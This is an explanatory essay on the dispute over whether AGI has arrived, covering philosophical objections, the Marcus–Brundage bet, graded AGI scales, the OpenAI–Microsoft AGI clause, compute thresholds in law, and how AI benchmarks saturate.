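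Vannacci does treat the inner workings as decisive. He argues that text prediction already explains what a language model does, whereas we have no comparable explanation of human behaviour. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but says that to show a system has achieved it, we would need behaviour that the system's known mechanism cannot fully explain.

If this test is taken literally, no computer could pass it, since everything a properly working computer does can be explained by its program and data. Vannacci may mean something weaker, that if we know how a model works, we should be able to predict roughly what it will be able to do. But then surprises could refute him, and there have been many. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054.

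### Imitation and the real thing

None of these results would persuade Edward Feser. In his view, Chen and colleagues are mistaken to define general intelligence as strong performance in areas such as mathematics and language, because a good enough imitation would also perform strongly. A miner would make the same mistake if he tried to prove that he had found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, since pyrite is also yellow.

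Feser distinguishes a thing's essence from the features that follow from it. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition, but heavy water is clear and liquid too. He thinks the essence of intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another. Skill in mathematics follows from that ability in people, but something else might produce the same skill in a machine. He therefore thinks the Turing test deals with the wrong question, because it concerns what would lead us to judge a machine intelligent, while the dispute is over what would make it intelligent.

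Feser thinks we already know the answer for computers, because they respond only to the form of symbols. Sometimes the form is a poor guide to the meaning, and the model makes a mistake that reveals it was following only the form. Its makers can fix the mistake with more data, but Feser thinks this only improves the simulation.

No observation could refute this view, and Feser doesn't claim that one could. He calls it a "conceptual point" about how computers work, not a hypothesis that competes to explain the evidence. When some readers of his blog asked what the view rules out, one suggested that a machine able to make revolutionary discoveries without human help would count against it. Another replied that Feser's argument does not depend on how good the imitation gets, which seems to be the correct reading. His analogy with pyrite works against him here, because pyrite is brittle and much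 lighter than gold, so a miner with doubts can run another test, whereas Feser's imitation of intelligence could pass every test.

The argument also needs a reason to treat brains differently from computers, because neurons respond to the physical properties of signals too. Feser has one, since he holds that the human intellect is not wholly physical. A reader who doubts that has much less reason to accept his conclusion about computers. Feser could also consistently agree that some future system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is about work and does not require a grasp of meaning.

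### A checklist fixed in advance

Gary Marcus has committed himself to something far easier to check, a bet with Miles Brundage. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out the terms in December 2024. If AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide. The tasks must not need ten separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed, and each should take no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The table lists the tasks in brief, with an estimate of where each stood at the start of December 2026.

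| Task | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, explain its plot and characters, invent nothing | Plausible, but the judges would have to test reliability |
| Do the same for a new novel | Plausible, with the same doubt |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Doubtful, because AI prose is still weak |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Close, after Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3 |
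| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Plausible, but the judges would have to test reliability |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Close on size, less so on reliability |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable, after the 2026 mathematics |
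| Turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check | Probably yes |

The case is strongest for the last task. Anthropic used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The bet's test is different, since it requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but it looks easy by comparison. On code, the bet requires models to succeed reliably. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 models would complete about half of the suitable tasks that take a person years, but that the tasks they complete 90% of the time would take a person more like hours or days.

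Writing is the main obstacle for Brundage. In late November Zvi still called AIs "remarkably bad" at it. If books and screenplays both fail, Brundage needs all the other eight tasks, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery, and whether Alpoge's part in the Riemann proof was small enough for it to count. Marcus therefore still looks more likely to win, though his September count, in which he credited Astra with one or two tasks, now seems low.

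A win for Marcus would be limited evidence against generality. He and Brundage did not agree that falling short of eight tasks would count as such evidence, and they describe four of the tasks as testing the limits of the most proficient humans.

### Who moved the goalposts?

The consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Its commentary argues that he helped develop the definition based on ten abilities, then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet when Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus didn't invent the tasks for the occasion, because the bet is ten months older than the definition. But Forrester has a point, because some of the tasks were meant to test for something more demanding than AGI from the start. Marcus and Brundage drew the list from two of Marcus's earlier essays, which proposed criteria both for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading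 humans.

His tests have also changed over the years. Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet and named five conditions, of which an AGI would have to meet at least three. The later bet requires eight out of ten, but it is easier in one respect, since it leaves out physical tasks such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer that the standard never changed. They argue that AGI always meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, and that the people announcing AGI weakened this standard by substituting benchmark scores or economic value. They are right about the benchmark scores. Jensen Huang's earlier declaration in 2026 is an even clearer case of a weak standard. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular billion-dollar app, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at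 zero.

Sceptics who treat the economic definitions as a recent dilution are wrong, since Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in industry and war. Appealing to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter does not help them much either. Legg and Hutter's scale has no pass mark, so sceptics have to choose one themselves before they can say that today's systems score too low.

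## The case against asking for a yes or no

People who say AGI exists and people who doubt it both need a threshold for what counts as AGI. Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for one, either because general intelligence does not exist or because it comes in degrees. Others accept that the question of whether AGI exists may have an answer, but think AI research would go better if it were not organised around AGI.

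### General intelligence in people and machines

Alison Gopnik denies that anything has general intelligence, and thinks AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". She gives children as an example of how abilities can conflict. Children learn fast and make new connections easily, she told Scientific American, but their rapidly changing minds also make them poor long-term planners. If abilities trade off like this, nothing can have all of them to the highest degree.

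The trade-off shows that no mind can be the best at everything, but a mind could still be good at most things. Adults plan better than children and can still learn new languages, though more slowly. The trade-off may also matter less for software, since a company can run one system that learns quickly alongside another that plans well.

The psychologist Steven Pinker reaches a similar conclusion from the meaning of "intelligence", which he defines as roughly the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The same pass in basketball is clever if a player wants to win and stupid if he is trying to lose, so Pinker thinks there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He accepts that people's scores on different tests share a general factor, but compares it to horsepower, which summarises a car's performance without explaining how the car moves. Before ChatGPT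 came out, he expected engineers to go on building better gadgets for particular purposes, and saw no reason to want the best automated driver to be a good babysitter as well.

The prediction has held up less well than the definition, because engineers did build systems with many uses. The same models now write software, prove theorems and play Pokémon. The definition is consistent with such systems, but it doesn't rule out general intelligence. If there are many goals and environments, we can ask how many of them one system can handle, which is roughly what Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's scale measures.

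Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, prefers the term "human-level AI" to AGI because he thinks people are not general either. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he calls humans "extremely specialised" and says we seem general only because we cannot imagine problems we could not understand. Computers are far better than we are at planning routes and solving equations.

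LeCun and three colleagues develop this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They propose replacing the concept of AGI with that of an intelligence that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people are incapable. They say Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is good at chess only by human standards, since computers play much better (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*). They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single algorithm can be the best at every possible problem.

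Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that similar arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. He is right about the theorem, which covers every logically possible problem, including those where past observations are no guide to what comes next. Nobody needs a machine to solve those. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a definition limited to what people can do isn't general, but this is a complaint about the name, and a machine that could do everything people can do would be just as important under another name.

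Using LeCun's own terms does not avoid the yes-or-no question either. He says human-level AI is still years away and that large language models will not lead to it, which is a "no" to a slightly different question. The proposed replacement for AGI also requires someone to decide which tasks matter and how quickly a system must learn them.

### AGI as a goal for research

A field can have a bad goal even if everyone knows what the goal is. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI is a bad goal partly because people do not know what it is. The sixteen researchers deliberately offer no definition of their own. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

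1. People who use the same word assume that they share a goal, even when they mean different things by it ("illusion of consensus").
2. Researchers cannot properly test claims about something nobody has defined, so vague talk of AGI encourages weak experiments ("supercharging bad science").
3. Researchers present the choice of which abilities count as intelligence as purely technical, although it also depends on political and ethical values ("presuming value-neutrality").
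4. A goal can become popular through money, fashion or luck, without good scientific or social reasons for it ("goal lottery").
5. Developers who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it ("generality debt").
6. The few companies with enough computing power set the goals, while people whom the technology affects and experts in other fields have little say ("normalized exclusion").

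The fifth and most distinctive of these concerns the meaning of generality. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight different things that AI researchers have meant by the term, including performing many tasks fixed in advance and being trainable for any task. A developer who doesn't choose between these meanings doesn't have to say which tests would show failure. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a product advertised as suitable for everything has no such standard conditions.

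They illustrate the goal lottery with the chase for top benchmark scores, which bring researchers money and reputation even when they are a poor measure of how well a system works in real use. They are wary even of François Chollet's ARC tests, which he designed to make memorised answers useless, because the tests became another contest for the top score.

They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them by different methods, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. A laboratory might, for example, aim to detect a particular cancer in routine scans and say in advance how many false alarms it would accept. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

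They also consider the reply that AGI should be better defined rather than abandoned. They admit that careful definitions can avoid some of the traps, and they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the rest. But they argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the term has such strong cultural associations that even cautious use of it feeds hype.

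The advice to be specific is good, but the argument has two weaknesses. Most of the traps, such as the chase for benchmark scores, exist even without AGI as a goal, and the paper gives examples of that goal making them worse but does not measure by how much. Its replacement goal is also at least as vague, since people disagree about what benefits human beings even more than about what counts as intelligence. In 2026, companies aiming at AGI produced models that proved famous theorems, so the goal has not prevented good science, but nobody knows what the same money would have achieved if spent on many narrower projects.

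People can reach a goal even if it is a bad one. A school might do harm by making its place in a league table its only aim, but it would still have a place in the table. The paper gives researchers a reason to stop aiming at AGI, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-6 Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to keep the concept without a single threshold. It separates performance, how well a system does a task, from generality, the range of tasks it can do. It judges systems by what they can do, whatever the method, and does not require physical abilities, though these would make a system more general. It grades autonomy separately, so a system that works only under close supervision can still rate highly on performance.

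The levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, except for the lowest, which compares it with an unskilled person. A "competent" translation system, for example, would match the median translator, not the median member of the public. The table gives the five levels and some of the paper's 2023 ratings. Level zero, below these five, is for things that are not AI, such as a calculator.

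| Level | Performance required | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks on command | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
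| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

These ratings are now old, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have published new ones for current systems. In April 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, reported that general systems from about 2024 still reached only "emerging" on this scale. Early in 2026, Benjamin Todd thought no general system had become "competent". Google DeepMind researchers, including Morris and Legg, returned to the subject in March 2026 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They propose comparing systems with people on ten mental faculties, but illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems. They think existing benchmarks are not good enough to make this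 comparison reliably for real systems.

A system like Astra would be hard to rate because the scale leaves important choices open. A level applies to a system's performance across most tasks, but the paper does not list the tasks or say how many count as most. Suppose a system outperforms 99% of skilled adults at 60 tasks out of 100 and only 10% of them at the other 40. The system is a virtuoso if "most" means more than half, but not even competent if it means at least 90. This is a realistic problem because current models are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

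Even a fixed list of tasks would leave room for argument. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about AGI, notes that no formal procedure determines when to revise the levels or the benchmarks behind them. The choice of benchmarks and any certification also remain linked to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems being judged. A company that chose the benchmarks for its own systems would have trouble persuading its rivals to accept the results.

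*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports a more basic objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The scale has five levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general, so it still treats generality as a yes-or-no question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality too, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide how to count tasks. Translation could be one task or several thousand, depending on whether each pair of languages counts separately.

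OpenAI's executives have described AGI in degrees without defining a scale. According to Huxiu, three of them gave different answers within ten days around Astra's launch. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Chen's figure means little unless we know how 80% differs from 79%, even though it sounds more precise than a yes or no.

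### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had a practical reason to make a single threshold for AGI work, because their business agreement depended on it. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The announcement described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each at the level of a world expert. The contract itself used the wording of OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news post about exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The two standards are quite different, because a system could outperform people at most paid work, as the charter requires, without being a world expert in anything.

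OpenAI stated on its website that the six directors of its nonprofit would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system, as VentureBeat reported at the time. OpenAI could therefore greatly disadvantage Microsoft by declaring that it had attained AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early (Fortune, 2025).

The two companies then added a profit threshold. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test about valuable work.

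A profit threshold measures how much a system earns, not whether it can do "most economically valuable work". A narrow system that was very good at placing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a general system might earn much less if competition kept prices low. Profit is also harder to check than it looks. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, ask how anyone would show that the AI itself had generated it. They also point out that a contractual threshold changes incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward delay or ambiguity about what a system can do.

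In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI took the final decision on AGI away from OpenAI's board. An independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Less would also depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same (OpenAI, 2026).

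Two months later the companies replaced the trigger with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause was dead, and The Decoder reported that it was gone. *Our structure*, OpenAI's current account of how it is organised, no longer mentions an exclusion for AGI.

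The history is good evidence that large payments should not depend on a word the parties understand differently, but it is weaker evidence that AGI is untestable. The companies never announced a panel decision, so nobody knows whether the experts could have agreed. Fixed dates would have been attractive even if the definition had been perfect. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, written before the April change, notes that OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue and preparing to sell stock to the public. Investors would have found it hard to value a company whose payments to Microsoft might end after a panel's vote.

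The idea of an AGI trigger persists in finance. Reuters also mentions a report that part of Amazon's recent investment in OpenAI could depend on the company going public or achieving AGI.

### Laws that leave AGI out

Legislators face a similar problem. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that it would be impossible to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. Two prominent laws instead rely on the amount of computation used to train a model.

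The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that qualify it for this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The developer can still argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

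A developer can estimate the computation needed to train a model before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure without deciding what intelligence is. The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar provision. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, limits on computing power would apply to the resulting models.

Insurance markets have taken the same approach. Catastrophe bonds pay out after disasters such as hurricanes, and vague terms in the early ones led to long disputes. Reuters describes how the market moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Such a bond might pay out after a storm that did little damage, but investors can at least agree on the wind speed.

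The amount of computation is also easy to check but imperfect. As training methods improve, a model that used 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations could be more capable than an older one that used twice the European threshold, but the law would presume high-impact capabilities only in the older model. The Commission can address this by adding models below the threshold, but its officials then need to measure what a model can do. They can look for particular dangerous abilities without deciding whether the model is an AGI.

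### Where people still need a threshold

Forecasters cannot avoid thresholds, because a forecast date has to be the date of some event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, shows how much the choice of event matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wordings of the same question could also move the answer by ten to fifteen years. AI has since advanced faster than most researchers expected, so these dates are probably too late, but a forecast for "AGI" is still of little use unless the forecaster specifies the event.

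Safety commitments need thresholds too. OpenAI has promised to stop competing with another project that comes close to AGI. If AGI is only a matter of degree, nothing fixes when that promise takes effect, and a company under commercial pressure could always say that the point was still some way off. Supporters of a graded scale can answer that a promise could take effect at a stated level, such as "expert". They would then need a list of tasks, a comparison group and a rule for combining the results, and the company would have as much reason to dispute those as it now has to dispute the meaning of "AGI".

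A better solution is to choose a threshold that matters for the decision being made. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments reconsider their plans when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Governments can use these triggers without agreeing on a definition of AGI, but the triggers need more detail. Models do much better on software whose results are easy to check, so one official could reasonably say that the software trigger had been met, while another insisted that it had not because it covered all software projects.

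Dropping the term "AGI" would not end the dispute either. Sarma and colleagues find that differences in definition explain only some of the disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. People with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions, even when they use the same definitions and data.

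## How benchmarks saturate and what a saturated benchmark shows

People on every side of the AGI dispute cite benchmark scores, but the highest scores are often the hardest to interpret. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

Benchmarks were already saturating before ChatGPT. GLUE, a collection of language tests, came out in 2018, and a harder version, SuperGLUE, followed a year later. In 2022 Ott and colleagues showed that saturation was common. Scores on a popular benchmark often rose quickly after its release, then levelled off as different models converged on similar solutions. But they did not define saturation numerically or analyse its causes. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues tried to do both in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026).

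### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that any model could get. If the top models' scores are close together but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated.

If the five best models score between 98% and 99% on a benchmark, no later model can do much better. But if they score between 40% and 41%, a better model might score 70%, and the benchmark would be useful again. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) presented the study in June and gave the first ARC-AGI test as an example of stagnation that a new type of model can end.

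Neither term depends on how well people do. Suppose people average 70% on a benchmark and the leading models score between 80% and 95%. The models have passed human level, but the benchmark still ranks them.

Companies use "saturate" more loosely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that Astra "saturates" both ARC-AGI-3 and Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of that mathematics benchmark, where it scored 98%. By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, one model cannot saturate a benchmark on its own, and Tier 4 still distinguished Astra from Claude Fable 5, which had scored 88% in June. But OpenAI's usage is also reasonable, because Tier 4 has almost no room left to show how much better Astra's successor is.

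### The saturation index

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. They start from the standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary if the test had contained different questions of the same kind. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, on a test with *n* questions, the usual formula is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with a smaller "effective" size, *n*<sup>α</sup>, and set α to 0.5, so that a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. The calculation then has three steps:

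1. Find the standard error of the gap between the best score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, and the fifth-best, *s*<sub>5</sub>: SE = √(*s*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sup>α</sup> + *s*<sub>5</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>5</sub>)/*n*<sup>α</sup>).
2. Divide the gap by that error: *R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>)/SE.
3. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: *S* = exp(−*R*²).

*S* is 1 when the two models have the same score and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues sort the values into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

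If the best model scores 95% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 94%, the effective size is 100, the standard error is about 0.032 and *R* is about 0.31. This makes *S* about 0.91, which is very high. If the fifth-best model had scored 85%, *R* would be about 2.4 and *S* about 0.003, which is very low.

If α is 1 instead, every question counts. With scores of 95% and 94%, the standard error falls to about 0.003, *R* rises to about 3.1, and *S* drops below 0.0001. The benchmark goes from very high saturation to very low, although the models and their answers are the same. The ordinary formula seems closer to the truth here, because a lead of 100 questions out of 10,000 is unlikely to be luck.

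Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with α at 1 the largest would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. A lower α could also be justified if many questions in a large benchmark resemble one another, since they would then carry less information than their number suggests. But Akhtar and colleagues did not measure how much less, and nothing shows that 0.5 is the right correction.

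In Akhtar and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, moving α from 0.5 to 1 hardly changes the order of the benchmarks (the rank correlation is 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same bin. Moving α to 0 leaves 23.3% in the same bin, and comparing the top three models instead of the top five leaves 48.3%. They note that most of the moves are to a neighbouring bin. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how close together their top scores are, but a poor way to decide whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

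The bins need care even for a benchmark as clearly saturated as MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five questions, and *S* was 0.92. With α at 1, *S* would be about 0.14, which counts as low, even though a five-question lead is within the range of chance by the usual 95% standard and there is little room left at the top.

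The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best model's score as a stand-in for the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly update the questions, had an *S* of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like stagnation.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from widely cited papers and from 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They narrowed these down to 60 text-based benchmarks, and a team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its languages and who wrote the questions. Of the 60, 29 had high or very high values of *S*, including 14 with very high values. Because of the ceiling problem, "29 saturated benchmarks" means 29 benchmarks on which the top models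 had similar scores. The scores are also old. The leading models in the examples date from 2025, and scores on FrontierMath, one of the 60, have since risen sharply.

They then tested six common beliefs about which benchmarks last.

| Belief | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than those with hidden questions | No difference found, but only 4 of the 60 were private |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | Higher rate for English, largely explained by age: the English-only benchmarks were 16 months older on average |
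| Benchmarks written by people last longer than partly or wholly machine-made ones | Partly supported: expert-written benchmarks were less saturated at similar ages, but so far the machine-made ones are too new to judge |
| Multiple-choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference between 28 closed and 31 open-ended benchmarks |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster | Some support for age, none for use once age is taken into account |
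| Benchmarks built from templates saturate faster than varied ones | No significant difference |

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping questions hidden does not prevent saturation, although developers often present secrecy as a safeguard. Their sample included only four private benchmarks, so they could easily have missed a large benefit. There is also no reason to expect secrecy to stop saturation if models are really improving, since better models will also do well on questions they have not seen. Secrecy can only help to show that leaked questions did not produce the score.

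Having experts write the questions is the most promising of the design choices. Two expert-written benchmarks, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), were still unsaturated after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks saturated more often, though they were also older. But experts tend to write harder questions than crowd workers, so the expert-written benchmarks may have lasted because they were harder. If so, they will saturate once models can answer the questions.

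Akhtar and colleagues describe age as the strongest predictor of saturation, but the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Age and the number of questions were more consistent predictors in a regression that included all the properties, with larger tests less saturated.

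The index's formula would have produced some of this correlation with test size even if size made no difference to how models behave. If the best models score 95% and 94%, *S* is 0.99 for a test with 100 questions and 0.38 for one with a million. Writing more questions is still good advice, since a longer test can detect smaller differences.

Age is also hard to interpret as a cause. When a benchmark is older, models have had more time to improve, its questions have had more time to spread across the web, and developers have had more time to train for it. Akhtar and colleagues say that their analysis does not identify the mechanism.

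### Four benchmarks in 2026

MMLU (2020) consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from school to professional level. Several models have scored above 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 leave MMLU out. The study also warns that a missing score does not prove saturation, since a developer may omit a benchmark because of its cost or an unflattering result.

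GPQA is a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 38.8% on Diamond, GPQA's best-known subset. By May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI considered GPQA "clearly saturated" (*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, 2026). *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 later scored 93.2% on Diamond, with an older model answering the questions that Fable refused. Counting the refusals as failures lowers the score to 55.6%. The lower score can help a chemist judge whether Fable will answer her questions, but it is a poor measure of how much science the model knows.

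Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of academic knowledge, and scores on it were still rising in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them that month, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by the software company Vellum. Anthropic's figures show a gain of about three points over Fable 5. Earlier in the year, progress might have seemed to be stalling because the three best results measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis were all between 54.4% and 55.5%, though two of them came from the same model at different settings.

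FrontierMath consists of original problems written by mathematicians. A typical one takes a researcher several hours, and the hardest take days. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 in Epoch's June results. Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 in September.

| Benchmark | Released | Recent high score | Date of score | Room left |
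|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | Above 90% (several models) | Reported August 2026 | Very little |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 93.2% (Claude Fable 5) | Mid-2026 | Very little |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 60.9% without tools, 65.0% with (Claude Fable 5.1) | September 2026 | Considerable |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 2024 | 87% (Claude Fable 5) | June 2026 | Some |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Later addition | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026 | Almost none |

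These scores come from different testers and settings, so they show roughly how close each benchmark is to saturation but should not be used to rank the models. Newer models have come out since. In November, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on the HLE-Diamond benchmark.

Tier 4 also has only 43 problems. Two are public, so each of the 41 private ones is worth 2.4 percentage points. OpenAI's exact figure for Astra, 97.6%, matches 40 correct answers out of 41. By 22 September, Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, according to henry's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

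### Why scores reach the ceiling

The simplest explanation is that models have become better at the task. This is clearly a large part of the explanation in mathematics. Early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, and within months Fable 5 scored 88%. In the same year AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they could not have memorised the proofs. The evidence is less direct for MMLU and GPQA, because their questions have known answers.

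Contamination can raise a score without any gain in ability. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute saturation both to better models and to the likely presence of many benchmarks in the training data. Studies of older models provide good evidence of such exposure. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Balloccu and colleagues that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. They also cite an experiment in which Deng and colleagues removed parts of real test questions and asked models to fill them in. GPT-4 and Claude did so with suspicious accuracy. Neither study shows how much the exposure raised scores, and the effect probably varies a great deal between benchmarks.

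Developers can also train a model for a test without using any of its questions. If they know that a benchmark consists of four-option chemistry questions, they can write thousands of similar ones, train a model on them, and keep whichever version scores best. The model may learn some chemistry, but it may also learn habits that work only on questions in that style. Akhtar and colleagues think that years of this kind of tuning partly explain why older benchmarks are more saturated. They cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real open-source software. OpenAI found that scores increasingly reflected how much the models had seen of the benchmark's projects, and less their general coding ability.

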